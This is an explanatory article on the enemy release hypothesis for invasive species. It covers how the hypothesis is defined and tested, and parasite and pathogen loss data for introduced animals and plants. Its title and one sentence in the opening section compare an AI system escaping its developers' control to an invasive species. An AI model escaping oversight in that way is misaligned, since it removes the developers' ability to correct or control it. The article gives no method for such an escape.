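# Tests of Enemy Release in Invasive Plants and Animals, and What They Imply for Escaped AI

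## What the enemy release hypothesis claims and how it can be tested

An invasive species is one that people have moved, deliberately or by accident, to a region where it did not evolve, and that has settled there, spread and done damage. Most introduced species do no known harm. Roy, Pauchard and colleagues (2023), in *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species*, count more than 37,000 introduced species with established populations worldwide, and evidence of harm for about 3,500 of them. The share known to be invasive ranges from 6% of introduced plants to 22% of introduced invertebrates. Roy and colleagues estimate that invasive species cost more than $423 billion in 2019, and link them, alone or alongside other causes, to 60% of recorded global extinctions.

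Ecologists have proposed many explanations for why some introduced species thrive; *Prey naïveté rather than enemy release* (2021) mentions a tally of 39. The enemy release hypothesis is among the best known. Enemies here are the parasites, pathogens, herbivores, predators and parasitoids (insects whose young grow in or on another animal and kill it) that harm a species. When people carry a species from its native range, where it evolved or has long lived, to a new region, its introduced range, many of its enemies stay behind. The hypothesis is that the resulting drop in enemy pressure helps the species succeed there.

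The enemy release hypothesis is the rationale for classical biological control, in which people import an invader's old enemies to suppress it, as *Plant–Insect Interactions in Biological Invasions* (2026) explains. But control programmes are poor tests of the hypothesis. Colautti, Ricciardi and colleagues (2004), in *Is invasion success explained by the enemy release hypothesis?*, report that roughly 40 to 80% of imported agents fail to control their target. They also note that a successful agent is itself an introduced species, which may be thriving because it left its own enemies behind. People have also applied the hypothesis to AI, comparing a system that escapes its developers' control to an introduced species.

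### From Thellung to the current definition

The earliest version of the enemy release hypothesis that Heger, Jeschke and colleagues found for *Hypothesis Description* (2024) is from 1915. The Swiss botanist Albert Thellung wrote in passing that newly introduced plants usually spread so strongly because the new region lacks their natural competitors and, often, some of their enemies. *Enemy release from the effects of generalist granivores* (2019), a study of an invasive desert grass, credits the English ecologist Charles Elton with proposing the hypothesis. His 1958 book on invasions became a founding text of the field. Elton also recognized the main complication, which is that a species that leaves its old predators and parasites behind immediately meets potential new ones.

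Most ecologists cite the version of the hypothesis that R. M. Keane and M. J. Crawley wrote for plants in 2002. It holds that a plant arriving in a foreign region should be less regulated by herbivores and other enemies, and should become more abundant and widespread as a result. *Enemy escape*, a 2017 review, lists three conditions for this to happen. Specialists, the enemies that attack one or a few related hosts, must usually fail to reach the new region. Specialists already living there must seldom switch to the newcomer, or switch slowly. Generalists there, which attack many hosts, must be unable to keep the newcomer's numbers down.

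In 2024 Heger and colleagues defined the hypothesis as the claim that a "reduced pressure by enemies in the non-native range contributes to invasion success." By pressure they mean the combination of how many enemy species there are, how many individuals of each, and how much harm each individual does. Their definition corrects a 2012 version, in which Jeschke and colleagues shortened the hypothesis to the claim that the absence of enemies in the introduced range is a cause of invasion success. That version was too strong, because introduced species rarely live without any enemies.

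The new wording is more accurate but harder to refute, because almost any invader might owe a little of its success to missing enemies. The useful questions are how much their absence contributes and how often. *Enemy escape* distinguishes explaining a particular invasion, which requires every assumption to hold for that species, from explaining invasions in general, which requires only that the assumptions hold frequently. A few counterexamples therefore don't refute the general claim.

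Heger and colleagues also list eleven variants of the hypothesis that researchers have used. Nine are causal, and the other two only compare numbers of enemies. One is that invasive species have fewer enemies than native species, and the other is that they have fewer than they had in their native range. Both could be true of a species whose success had nothing to do with enemies.

### The three links

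The enemy release hypothesis holds that an introduced species leaves behind enemies that limited it in its native range, and that losing them causes it to do better in its new range. If the species didn't lose enemies, if those enemies didn't limit it, or if losing them didn't help it, the hypothesis fails for that species.

**Enemy loss** means that an introduced species has fewer enemy species, or suffers less infection or damage, in its new range than in its native range. Several processes make this likely. A few founders carry only some of the parasites found in the whole population. Infected individuals may die on the way, and importers may pick the healthiest-looking stock. Some animals travel at a life stage that lacks the adults' parasites, as zebra mussels may when they arrive as drifting larvae. Many parasites need two or more host species to complete their life cycle, and die out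 where one of those hosts is missing. Colautti and colleagues, who describe these processes, conclude that every introduced species should lose enemies, whether or not it becomes a pest.

That conclusion counts against enemy loss alone as an explanation for invasions. If practically all introduced species lose enemies, but fewer than a tenth are known to be invasive, something else must separate invasive species from the rest. It could be how much the lost enemies had limited each species.

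**A native enemy effect** is the amount by which enemies reduce a species' growth, survival, reproduction or numbers in its native range. A species that its enemies barely affected at home has nothing to gain by losing them. Ecologists argued through much of the twentieth century about how often enemies hold populations down, partly because they had so little data. Woiwod and Hanski (1992) looked for signs that population growth slows as numbers rise, and found them in 69% of 94 aphid species and 29% of 263 moth species. When they dropped records shorter than 20 years, the figures rose to 84% and 57%. Even then, they could not tell whether enemies or competition within the species caused the slowing. *Enemy escape* describes a present consensus that enemies regulate many species at many times, but not always. For example, Jongejans and colleagues (2006) found that removing seed-eating insects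 from the nodding thistle in its native range raised its population growth more than 2.5-fold.

**Release** is an improvement in performance or abundance caused by the loss of enemies. Researchers who study enemies often use the word more loosely, for any shortage of enemies. Colautti and colleagues object to this and suggest "enemy reduction" for cases where researchers have counted enemies without measuring their effect. They also warn that what counts as an improvement depends on what limits the plant's numbers. Making more seeds than its relatives at home helps a plant little if competition with its new neighbours limits its numbers, and competing better helps it little on disturbed ground, where the supply of seed sets the limit.

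### Two designs and four measurements

Biogeographic studies compare a species in its native range with the same species in its introduced range. Community studies compare an introduced species with native species in the same place, often close relatives. Only biogeographic studies can show enemy loss, because loss is a change from what the species had in its native range. An introduced species may have lost most of its parasites and still carry as many as the native species around it, or it may have lost none and carry fewer because it never had many.

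The community comparison is still worth making because an invader competes with its neighbours, not with its relatives overseas. *Exotic plants accumulate and share herbivores yet dominate communities via rapid growth* (2021) therefore distinguishes "biogeographical enemy release" from "community enemy release". Enemy release implies that generalist enemies in the new region should harm the newcomer less than they harm native species, whereas biotic resistance, the idea that species already living in a place limit a newcomer, implies that they should harm it more. Biogeographic and community comparisons have often given different results, with the biogeographic ones more favourable to enemy release.

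In either design, researchers measure four things. Enemy richness is the number of enemy species recorded on a host. Prevalence is the percentage of a population that is infected. Damage is visible injury, such as the share of leaf area eaten by insects. Performance covers growth, survival, reproduction and, in some studies, abundance. The conclusions a measurement can support depend on the design and on whether researchers manipulated the enemies.

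| Measurement | In a biogeographic comparison | In a community comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy richness | Tests enemy loss, as a count of species | Shows whether the newcomer has fewer enemy species than its neighbours |
| Prevalence | Tests enemy loss, as infection | Shows whether fewer of its individuals carry infections |
| Damage | Tests enemy loss, as injury | Shows whether enemies injure it less |
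| Performance, with enemies left alone | Shows whether the species does better abroad, for whatever reason | Shows whether it outdoes its neighbours, for whatever reason |
| Performance, with and without enemies | Tests the native enemy effect at home, and release when done in both ranges | Tests whether enemies hold it back less than they hold back its neighbours |

Richness is the easiest of the four to measure, because researchers can compile it from published records without fieldwork. Torchin and colleagues did so for 26 animal species and found that introduced populations had about half as many parasite species as native ones. But a species list can miss a large change in how common an enemy is. One smut fungus attacks the flowers of bladder campion in both its native and introduced ranges, so comparing species lists would show no loss of it. Lorne Wolfe's 2002 survey found the fungus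 in 36% of native populations but only 8% of introduced ones.

Lists of enemies can also show losses that never happened. Each population in a large native range may have its own set of enemies, and the founders usually came from a small part of that range. Colautti and colleagues argue that a count from the whole native range includes many enemies the founders never carried, and that the right baseline is the population they came from.

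To test causation, researchers run exclusion experiments. They keep enemies away from some individuals, for instance with insecticide, fungicide or sterilised soil, and compare them with individuals left exposed. *Escape from natural enemies depends on the enemies, the invader, and competition* (2020) states that if the hypothesis is right, keeping enemies away should help the species more in its native range than in its introduced range.

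Suppose a plant reaches 60 grams at home when exposed to enemies and 100 grams when protected. Abroad, it reaches 95 grams exposed and 100 protected. Enemies reduce its weight by 40% at home and 5% abroad, which is the pattern the hypothesis predicts. Now suppose exposed plants again weigh 60 grams at home and 95 abroad, but protection adds almost nothing in either place. The plant still grows larger abroad, but for some reason other than missing enemies, perhaps richer soil. A researcher who weighed only exposed plants could not tell these two cases apart. *Enemy release from the effects of generalist granivores* and *Escape from natural enemies* both note that few studies have run the experiment in both ranges.

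### A formula for release

Losing many enemies is not the same as losing the ones that matter. In 2004 two ecologists who study parasites put the point into a formula for what they called demographic release, R:

R = Σ (M × V) over all enemies in the native range − Σ (M × V) over all enemies in the introduced range

M is the mean abundance of one enemy species on the host, and V is its virulence, the harm it does per unit of abundance. Each enemy contributes M × V to the host's burden, and the sum over all enemies is the total burden in a range. Release is the difference between the totals in the native and introduced ranges.

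A host's total burden from enemies can differ greatly from what a count of enemy species would suggest. In an invented example, a host has ten enemies at home. Nine contribute 0.01 each and the tenth contributes 0.50, for a total burden of 0.59.

- If the host loses the nine minor enemies and keeps the tenth, it has lost 90% of its enemy species, and its release is 0.09.
- If it loses only the tenth, it has lost 10% of its enemy species, and its release is 0.50.

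A study that only counted enemy species would rank these two cases in the wrong order. The sum for the introduced range also includes any enemies the host picks up after it arrives. If the host left all ten enemies behind and then acquired one new enemy contributing 0.60, its release would be −0.01, so it would be slightly worse off than before.

Which enemies a host is likely to lose depends on how it loses them. A small founding group tends to leave rare enemies behind, but Colautti and colleagues note that the common ones usually do most of the harm. Losing only the rare ones would therefore usually bring the host little relief. Deaths in transit, by contrast, tend to remove the most harmful infections, because the hosts carrying them are the most likely to die before they arrive.

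The formula is very hard to use. When its inventors published it, they knew of no study that had measured all its terms, and virulence is the hardest to measure. The formula also describes release at a single moment. Introduced species gain new enemies over time, which is why *When the novelty wears off* (2025) treats release as temporary. A measured value therefore depends partly on how long ago the species arrived. In *A mechanistic framework of enemy release*, Brian and Catford (2023) keep the impact and diversity of enemies as factors and add a third, host adaptation. They list seven circumstances that alter these factors, including time since introduction, resource supply and how closely the newcomer is related to native species. They argue that studies testing different factors in different circumstances will disagree even if each is sound.

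### Regulatory and compensatory release

Host adaptation matters because a species can benefit from losing an enemy that did it little harm. Colautti and colleagues distinguish two routes. In regulatory release, a poorly defended host loses an enemy that killed it, stunted it or cut its reproduction, and it benefits immediately. In compensatory release, the host's good defences had kept the damage low but took resources to maintain. With the enemy gone, the host can shift those resources from thorns, toxins or immune responses to growth and seed.

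Compensatory release is slower. An individual may put fewer resources into defence within its own lifetime, or natural selection may favour less defended individuals over generations. Blossey and Nötzold proposed the evolutionary version in 1995 as the "evolution of increased competitive ability", and Colautti and colleagues describe the tests of it as conflicting. A later refinement, the shifting defence hypothesis, accounts for the generalist enemies that an introduced species still meets. It predicts that introduced populations will lose resource-intensive defences against specialists, keep or strengthen less demanding ones against generalists, and put the freed resources into growth or reproduction.

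The two routes can operate together, as when a predator both injures its prey and forces it to put resources into defence, but testing them requires different evidence. The formula for R includes only the regulatory route, because an enemy that a host fends off successfully has a low virulence and adds almost nothing to the sum. A short exclusion experiment can also miss compensatory release, because a plant whose toxin production is inherited will keep making toxins for a season after the insects have gone. Compensatory release requires defence to use substantial resources. Otherwise, a species can lose many enemies that it resisted well and gain nothing. The species also gains nothing from this route if enemies in the new region provoke the same defences as the old ones did.

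### The log response ratio

Studies of enemy release report their results in grams, seeds, parasite species and percentages of leaf area. A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies statistically, needs to put them on one scale. Ecologists commonly use the log response ratio, the natural logarithm of one group's mean divided by another's:

log response ratio = ln (mean of group A ÷ mean of group B)

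The natural logarithm of the ratio of introduced to native means is zero when the means are equal. If a species has ten enemy species at home and five abroad, the ratio is 0.5 and its logarithm is about −0.69. A doubling gives +0.69. This symmetry is one reason for taking the logarithm. The plain ratios for a halving and a doubling, 0.5 and 2, average 1.25, an apparent increase of 25%, while their logarithms average zero.

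Raising e to the power of a log response ratio gives the ordinary ratio between the two groups, which can then be expressed as a percentage difference. Lacza, Mizuno and colleagues (2026) do this for organic and conventional cereal yields in *One dataset, four meta-analyses*, where a pooled value of −0.32 means that organic yields were about 27% lower. In the invented exclusion experiment above, the log response ratio of protected to exposed plants is 0.51 at home and 0.05 abroad, and the difference of 0.46 measures the release. The sign depends on which group is the numerator, so both values would be negative if the ratio were exposed to protected plants.

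*The meta-analysis of response ratios in experimental ecology* (1999) worked out how much a log response ratio should vary by chance, which lets analysts give more weight to more precise studies. The pooled average can still mislead when results vary widely between studies, and Lacza and colleagues warn against using it alone to predict what will happen in a new setting. The log response ratio is also undefined when either mean is zero. This rules out calculating one for enemy richness in a species that has lost all its enemies, the most extreme case the hypothesis allows. An analyst must leave that species out, add a small constant to the counts or choose another measure.

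## Parasite counts in 26 introduced animals

*Introduced species and their missing parasites* (Torchin, Lafferty and colleagues, 2003) compared the parasites of 26 animal host species in their native and introduced ranges to test for enemy loss. The hosts were molluscs, crustaceans, fishes, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, and most of the parasites were flatworms and roundworms.

A species could enter the comparison only if someone had already surveyed its parasites in both its native and introduced ranges, which probably favours common animals and pests. The 26 species therefore can't have been a random sample of all introduced animals, although a press release from the University of California, Santa Barbara, where Torchin worked, describes them as randomly chosen. All 26 had also established themselves abroad, so there was no group of failed introductions to compare them with.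 Colautti and colleagues reviewed the field a year later and found no study that had tested enemy release in harmless introduced species.

The parasite lists came from published surveys. Searching a larger area tends to turn up more parasite species, so Torchin and colleagues standardised the area sampled and averaged the number of species across areas instead of adding them up. Their figure for the native range is therefore closer to the number of parasite species in one population than to the total known from that host.

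### Sixteen at home, seven abroad

The average host had 16 parasite species in its native range. It brought fewer than three of them to the new region, losing about 13, and picked up about four others there. It therefore had about seven parasite species in the introduced range, or 44% of the number in its native range.

Four parasite species gained for 13 lost is 31%, but the published average for these animals is about 25%. Rounding may explain some of the gap, since "fewer than three" and "about four" are loose figures. The rest can arise because the average of several ratios need not equal the ratio of the averages. Suppose one host loses 20 parasite species and gains 7 (35%), and another loses 6 and gains 1 (about 17%). On average they lose 13 and gain 4, which is 31%, but the average of their two percentages is 26%. Dividing the averages gives more weight to the host that lost more parasites,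 while averaging the percentages counts both hosts equally. So 31% estimates how much of the total loss new parasites offset, and 25% estimates how much of a typical host's loss they offset.

Torchin and colleagues say the gains are small because local parasites have difficulty adapting to an unfamiliar host. But some hosts gain far more than the average. Introduced fishes in England and Wales had kept less than 9% of the parasite species known from their native ranges, but they had acquired so many local parasites that the mean number per population did not differ significantly between their native and introduced ranges.

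Prevalence, the share of animals infected, was also lower in the introduced populations, averaging less than half that in native ones. Most of this drop came from parasite species that were missing entirely, and declines in the remaining parasites contributed much less. For example, if four parasites each independently infect 20% of a native population, about 59% of the animals carry at least one. If only one of the four reaches the new region and still infects 20% of the animals there, prevalence falls from 59% to 20%.

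This detail helps to identify the cause. If introduced animals had fewer infections because they lived in sparser populations or healthier surroundings, most of the remaining parasites would probably have become rarer too. The results fit better with one-off events, during or soon after the journey, that eliminated some parasites but not others.

Colautti and colleagues also cite an earlier review of marine invaders, by three of the same researchers, in which introduced populations had fewer parasite species than native ones but more than twice the average parasite prevalence. They suggest that a small founding group may have too little genetic variety to resist disease well, and that its members have no evolved defences against the parasites they meet on arrival. They knew of no direct test of this idea.

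### How a host loses its parasites

The first losses happen when no founder carries a given parasite, which parasitologists call "missing the boat". If a parasite infects a share p of the source population, the chance that none of n randomly drawn founders carries it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a parasite that infects 5% of hosts, that chance is 36% with 20 founders and less than one in 10,000 with 200. If a parasite infects half the population, at least one of 20 founders would almost certainly carry it.

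The second kind of loss affects parasites that need more than one host. Trematodes, a group of parasitic flatworms, often pass through a snail before they mature in a bird or a fish. Dobson and May suggested in 1986 that parasites that spread directly from host to host may establish about ten times as successfully as those with complex life cycles.

More recent work suggests that how a parasite spreads matters as well as how many hosts it needs. Nichols, Estandía and colleagues (2026), in *Transmission Strategy Modulates Parasite Biogeography in an Island‐Colonising Bird*, searched for parasite DNA in the blood of 381 silvereyes, small songbirds that have colonised many South Pacific islands, and compared birds from 25 islands with birds from mainland Australia. Parasites carried by flying insects were less diverse on the islands, but an island's distance from the mainland made little further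 difference. Parasites that need several hosts and aren't carried by flying insects or ticks declined sharply with distance. So did parasites that spread through droppings and contaminated surroundings, even though these need only one host. Silvereyes mostly reached these islands by themselves, some of them hundreds of thousands of years ago, so the pattern may differ for animals that people ship.

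The third kind of loss happens after arrival, when there are too few hosts to keep an infection going. Many parasites spread more slowly when hosts are sparse. If transmission is proportional to density, an animal that would infect two others at 100 hosts per square kilometre will infect only 0.8 at 40. Ten cases then lead to eight, then about six, and the infection dies out. The threshold in this example is 50 hosts per square kilometre, where each case leads to one new case. A new population usually starts small, so it may spend its first years below the threshold and lose parasites that its founders brought. Later growth does not restore them unless more infected animals arrive.

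Introduced populations of the black rat carried 38% of its native parasite species, about twice the average of three in 16, possibly because more infected animals arrived. People have introduced black rats repeatedly, and each shipment gives the parasites another chance to arrive. Later arrivals also join an established population, which is more likely to be dense enough for parasites to spread. This is an after-the-fact explanation for one species, but it follows directly from the mechanisms above.

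Repeated introductions help some parasites more than others. *Founder effects and species introductions* (Blakeslee, Haram and colleagues, 2019) examined the eastern mudsnail, which reached the west coast of North America from the east coast, and four of its trematode parasites. According to the summary in *An evolutionary perspective on marine invasions*, the snail had lost little genetic diversity, probably because many snails travelled in repeated shipments of oysters. All four parasites showed strong signs of descent from a few founders, though these were weaker in parasites that mature in birds than in those that mature in fish. All four became established, so the study concerns lost genetic diversity rather than lost species, but it shows how a parasite can pass through a much narrower bottleneck than its host.

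### Two objections to counting

Scientists may find more parasites in a host's native range because they have looked harder there. Torchin and colleagues checked this by randomly sampling 26 papers (a number unrelated to the 26 host species) on the parasites of rats, mosquitofish and rabbits. Only five dealt with introduced populations. Colautti and colleagues expect the imbalance to be worst for recent invasions, because the introduced population has had less time to spread and attract study.

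Researchers find more parasite species when they search more, because rare ones are easy to miss. McManus, Galan and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal study of a rodent invasion reveals shifts in host pathogen interactions*, sampled up to 24 rodents of each species per site and season. They chose 24 because that gives a 95% chance of including at least one carrier of a pathogen that infects 12% of the population. By the same calculation, a sample of 120 would give a similar chance for a pathogen that infects only 2.5%. If researchers examined 120 animals at home and 24 abroad, they would record a loss of rare parasites even if the two populations were identical.

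Averaging across areas removes part of this bias, because an extra survey of the native range can only raise a combined total but does not push an average in either direction. Averaging cannot correct for some surveys being more thorough, with more animals dissected or more kinds of parasite looked for. The fall in prevalence is better evidence, because the parasites that a small survey misses are mostly rare. Rare parasites infect few animals, so missing them is unlikely to halve prevalence. Uneven effort could exaggerate the loss that Torchin and colleagues measured, but it probably does not explain all of it.

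The second objection is that a list for the whole native range includes parasites that the founders never carried. Colautti and colleagues call the resulting shortfall an apparent reduction. Suppose a host has 16 parasites in each of three native regions, 40 across all three, and seven in its introduced range. It has lost 83% of its parasites compared with the total, but 56% compared with the regional average. If the founders came from a fourth region with only ten parasites, the loss is 30%.

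Averaging let Torchin and colleagues avoid the first and largest of these errors, but not the last, because an average describes the place the founders came from only if that place was typical. Colautti and colleagues doubt that it usually is. For instance, most aquatic species introduced to the North American Great Lakes probably came from populations that were already invading north-western Europe, since the ships sailed from there. Those populations may have lost parasites in an earlier move.

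The European starling shows that a large difference between continental parasite lists can be entirely an artefact of the baseline chosen. Valente, Ibañez and colleagues (2014), in *Helminth parasites of the European starling (Sturnus vulgaris)*, give totals of 79 species of parasitic worm in Eurasia and 35 in North America, 56% fewer, and found six in Argentina. But when ecologists in 2005 accounted for the North American founders not being a random draw from all of Eurasia, they found no evidence that starlings had lost any worm species after colonising the continent. This result concerns one bird and one group of parasites, so it does not overturn an average across 26 hosts.

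Researchers can seldom count parasites in the population an introduced animal came from. Bank voles in Ireland are a near exception, because they have a single known point of introduction, near Foynes in County Limerick, and probably came from Germany, based on their mitochondrial DNA. McManus and colleagues tested DNA from the spleens of 498 of these voles for bacteria and other microbes that may cause disease, and found a pattern consistent with enemy release. But they compared the Irish voles with native voles from France, where another team had used the same method in 2021, rather than with voles from the probable source population.

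### Parasites of five invasive mammals

Schatz and Park (2025), in *Evidence for the Vacated Niche Hypothesis in Parasites of Invasive Mammals*, asked the same question about a wider range of parasites. They used the Global Mammal Parasite Database, which compiles published sampling records for viruses, bacteria, protozoa and arthropods such as ticks, as well as worms. Only five hosts had enough data. For each host, they called a parasite retained if the records showed it in both the native and introduced ranges, lost if only in the native range, and acquired if only in the introduced range.

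| Host | Introduced range | Parasite species at home | Parasite species abroad | Retained | Lost | Acquired | Fall in richness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red deer | North America | 104 | 31 | 17 | 87 | 14 | 70% |
| Raccoon | Asia | 126 | 18 | 7 | 119 | 11 | 86% |
| Chamois | Europe, outside its native range | 58 | 22 | 13 | 45 | 9 | 62% |
| Wild boar | North America | 76 | 16 | 9 | 67 | 7 | 79% |
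| Red fox | North America | 127 | 38 | 25 | 102 | 13 | 70% |

The average number of parasite species fell from 98 to 25. The drop was statistically significant (p = 0.026) in a test that accounted for how closely related the hosts are. Acquired parasites replaced only about 13% of those lost.

These numbers are far higher than the 16 and seven that Torchin and colleagues reported, partly because Schatz and Park included more kinds of parasite and partly because they pooled all the records from each range. Pooling leaves their counts open to the source-region objection. For example, they defined the wild boar's native range to include parts of Europe, Asia and Africa, and no founding group could have carried the parasites of all three continents. The 75% fall is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and it does not show that mammals lose more parasites than the 26 hosts in the earlier study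 did.

Schatz and Park handled sampling effort better. Each host had to meet minimum standards for sampling in both ranges, and the lost parasites were about as well studied as the retained ones, both in publications per parasite and in animals examined per study. The "lost" parasites are therefore less likely to be obscure species that nobody looked for abroad. Acquired parasites were less well studied, and Schatz and Park expect future surveys to find more of them, which would shrink the net loss. Their selection rule may also have affected the result. A host needed at least five retained and five acquired parasites to qualify, so the five mammals studied could not include one that arrived with almost no parasites or acquired almost none.

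Schatz and Park also tested four predictors that might explain why some hosts lost more parasites than others: the time since the invasion, the host's usual population density, the size of its home range, and the difference in climate between the two regions. They compared each predictor with the proportional fall in richness and with three measures of how much the mix of parasites had changed. None of the 16 combinations gave a significant result. With five hosts, only a very strong relationship would have been significant, so this is little evidence that the predictors don't matter. Time since arrival did matter in the European green crab, where it accounted for 83% of the variation in parasite richness among five introduced populations.

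The main purpose of the mammal study was to find out which parasites a host acquires. The vacated niche hypothesis holds that when a host loses a parasite, a related parasite is well placed to replace it. Related parasites tend to use a host in similar ways and compete inside it, so the absence of one should help its relatives. The usual examples are viruses such as monkeypox, where human cases have raised concern since the eradication of smallpox, a related virus.

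To test the idea, Schatz and Park counted how many taxonomic levels, such as genus, family and order, separated each host's acquired parasites from their closest relatives among the lost ones. They compared these distances with those between randomly drawn pairs of parasites. In one test they drew the pairs from the lost parasites and from parasites that live in the new region but had not infected the host. In the other they drew them from all the parasites known to infect that host. Lost and acquired parasites were more closely related than expected by chance for four of the five kinds of parasite in the first test (all but protozoa) and for all five in the second. Most of the individual results were statistically significant. House sparrows in the Americas fit the same pattern, since they lost the malaria parasites and related blood parasites of their native range and acquired local ones.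 The chamois fit it less well, since it lost all its parasitic worms and gained none.

If related parasites regularly move into these openings, some of a newcomer's relief will be temporary, though it is hard to predict how much from a list of species. Earlier work with the same database linked high parasite richness to higher mortality in hoofed mammals, but Schatz and Park had no survival data to test whether the five invaders benefited from having fewer parasites. They also warn that a new parasite may do more or less harm than the relative it replaces.

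## Fungi and viruses on 473 European plants in the United States

The animal studies depended on hosts whose parasites someone had already surveyed in both ranges. In *Release of invasive plants from fungal and viral pathogens*, Mitchell and Power (2003) started from a random sample of plants and then looked up their diseases. The sample was 473 flowering plants native to Europe and naturalised in the United States, meaning that they survive there in wild populations. Mitchell, Blumenthal and colleagues (2010), who later reused part of the data in *Controls on pathogen species richness in plants’ introduced and native ranges*, explain that the sample was drawn from all such plants. It could therefore include harmless species as well as weeds, but not introductions that failed.

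For each plant, Mitchell and Power searched databases, mostly online, for every virus, rust, smut and powdery mildew reported to infect it naturally, with separate searches for Europe and the United States. Rusts, smuts and powdery mildews are fungi that feed on living leaves, stems and flowers, and most depend on a living host. The counts exclude bacteria, insects and root diseases, which may follow a different pattern. European beachgrass, for example, has 33% fewer species of root-infecting fungi in California than in the Netherlands, but 90% fewer species of harmful root nematodes (microscopic worms).

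A plant that grows across a continent meets more pathogens than one found in only a few states, so an introduced plant might have fewer pathogens just because its range is small. Mitchell and Power therefore included each plant's range size in their analysis, estimating it from the states or provinces where the plant occurs. In their review, *Parasites, pathogens, and invasions by plants and animals*, Torchin and Mitchell (2004) report that widespread plants had more pathogens in both the native range and the United States, but the number rose more steeply with range size in the native range. At any given range size, plants had fewer pathogens in the United States.

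The source-region objection still applies after this adjustment. Each native list covers all of Europe, so the escape rates are probably too high even if uneven searching caused no bias.

### From escape rates to net losses

Torchin and Mitchell give separate fungal rates for 401 wild plants and 72 crops. The escape rate, E, is the share of a plant's European pathogens with no record on that plant in the United States. The accumulation rate, A, is the number of new pathogens divided by the number that the plant escaped. Because A is a share of the losses and not of the original number, the two rates combine like this:

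US pathogen species as a share of the European number = (1 − E) + (A × E)

For fungi on wild plants, E is 0.98 and A is 0.07, which gives 0.02 + 0.069, or about 9%. Out of every 100 fungal species that infect a plant in Europe, two also infect it in the United States, where it gains about seven new ones. Crops keep 15 out of 100 fungal species and gain 21, for a total of 36. For viruses, E and A are both 0.45, so plants keep 55 out of 100 and gain 20, for a total of 75.

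| Pathogens | Plants | Species per plant in Europe | Escaped | Gained, as a share of those escaped | Species per plant in the US | US number as a share of European |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fungi on wild plants | 401 | 3.1 | 98% | 7% | 0.27 | 9% |
| Fungi on crops | 72 | 6.1 | 85% | 25% | 2.2 | 36% |
| All fungi | 473 | 3.6 | 95% | 11% | 0.57 | 16% |
| Viruses | 473 | 0.49 | 45% | 45% | 0.37 | 75% |
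| Fungi and viruses | 473 | 4.0 | 89% | 13% | 0.94 | 23% |

The rows for all fungi and for fungi and viruses together come from multiplying each group's rates by its number of plants and its pathogens per plant. The rebuilt figures, 84% fewer fungi and 25% fewer viruses per plant, are close to the 84% and 24% that Mitchell and Power report. The combined decline of 77% matches the figure in the National Wildlife Federation's *Space Invaders*, a popular account of the study.

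Torchin and Mitchell write that the 473 plants escaped over 90% of their fungi and viruses, but the rates in the same review give 89%, and rounding does not explain the difference. The higher figure may be an average of each plant's own percentage, and the 25% for animals may be the same kind of average.

However it is calculated, the pooled figure mostly reflects fungi. They make up 88% of the European total, because the average plant has 3.6 recorded fungi there and 0.5 viruses. Giving the two groups equal weight would lower the escape rate to 70%. The pooled figure does not show that plants kept more than half of their viruses.

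The average for fungi also hides a large difference between wild plants and crops. The wild plants averaged 0.27 fungal species each in the United States, so roughly seven in ten or more must have had no recorded rust, smut or powdery mildew there. The 72 crops make up 15% of the sample but account for nearly 60% of the fungal total there. Farmers grow crops densely over large areas for many years, which exposes them to more pathogens and lets more of those pathogens persist. Repeated shipments of seed and live plants would also give European pathogens more chances to reach the United States.

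### Why plants lose more fungi than viruses

Torchin and Mitchell suggest that the difference between fungi and viruses comes from how many hosts each can use. Many rusts, smuts and mildews are specialists, which can cross an ocean only on the plant they infect or a close relative. A generalist can arrive on any of its hosts. Suppose each host species has a 5% chance of carrying a given pathogen to the new region. A pathogen with one host then has a 5% chance of arriving, while one with ten hosts has a chance of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Once there, the generalist can also live on other plants while its original host is still scarce.

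Host range could also explain the gains. A generalist virus already in the United States may be able to infect a European plant as soon as they meet, whereas a specialist rust would usually have to adapt first. Plants regained 20% of their original number of viruses and 11% of their original number of fungi. That gap is much smaller than the one between the accumulation rates of 45% and 11%, because plants lost so few viruses to begin with.

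The plant studies available in 2004 had not tested this explanation directly, for instance by comparing specialist and generalist fungi on the same plants. Animal studies gave it mixed support. Kennedy and Bush (1994) found that introduced fishes lose specialist parasites more readily than generalists. Cornell and Hawkins (1993) found that plant-eating insects have a higher proportion of generalist parasitoids where they are introduced than where they are native. But those insects gained specialists and generalists at the same rate, which would be unexpected if generalists were much quicker to attack a newcomer.

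The virus records are also sparse. The average of 0.49 per plant means at least half of the plants had no known virus in Europe, and a plant with no known viruses cannot be recorded as losing any. If most of the records come from crops, which people have more reason to test, some of the difference between viruses and fungi could be a difference between crops and wild plants. That cannot explain all of it, because crops also escaped 85% of their fungi.

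### Pathogen loss and weed lists

Enemy loss is too common to explain by itself why only a few introduced species become pests, but the size of the loss might explain it. Mitchell and Power tested this and found that plants that had lost their pathogens more completely were more widely reported as harmful invaders, both on farmland and in natural areas.

Mitchell and Power found a second pattern among noxious agricultural weeds, which are plants that a government has designated as harmful. Weeds that had picked up more new pathogens in the United States were designated noxious over a smaller area. Mitchell and Power interpret the first pattern as support for enemy release and the second as support for biotic resistance. The two ideas are compatible because a plant can benefit from leaving its old pathogens behind and still be harmed by new ones.

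Some reports describe new pathogens harming invaders. *Disease in Invasive Plant Populations* (Goss, Kendig and colleagues, 2020) describes a powdery mildew in southwest Ohio that reduces the fitness of garlic mustard, an invasive herb. Nearby native plants are also susceptible, but they escape the damage by reproducing earlier in the season.

The correlation with weed reputations is better evidence for the hypothesis than a count of lost pathogens, because it links the size of the loss to an outcome, but it doesn't show release. As Torchin and Mitchell describe it, the pattern holds among harmful invaders, so it distinguishes widespread nuisances from more local ones, not harmful plants from harmless ones. A weed's reputation also depends on what people grow and value. The comparison doesn't measure whether the plant grows better, or becomes more common, in the United States than in Europe.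 Torchin and Mitchell call the analyses "entirely correlative" and ask for experiments in both ranges.

Official lists are a rough measure of harm. Lakoba, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of US State Regulated Weed Lists*, counted 3,210 listings of 1,249 species in 46 states, an average of fewer than three states per species. They conclude that the lists are a poor reflection of the weeds actually present in each state, and that states tend to regulate a plant only after it has become widespread. *Plant regulatory lists in the United States are reactive and inconsistent* found that neighbouring states' lists overlap by only 16.8% on average. Both studies are more recent than Mitchell and Power's, but the lists were probably not much better in 2003.

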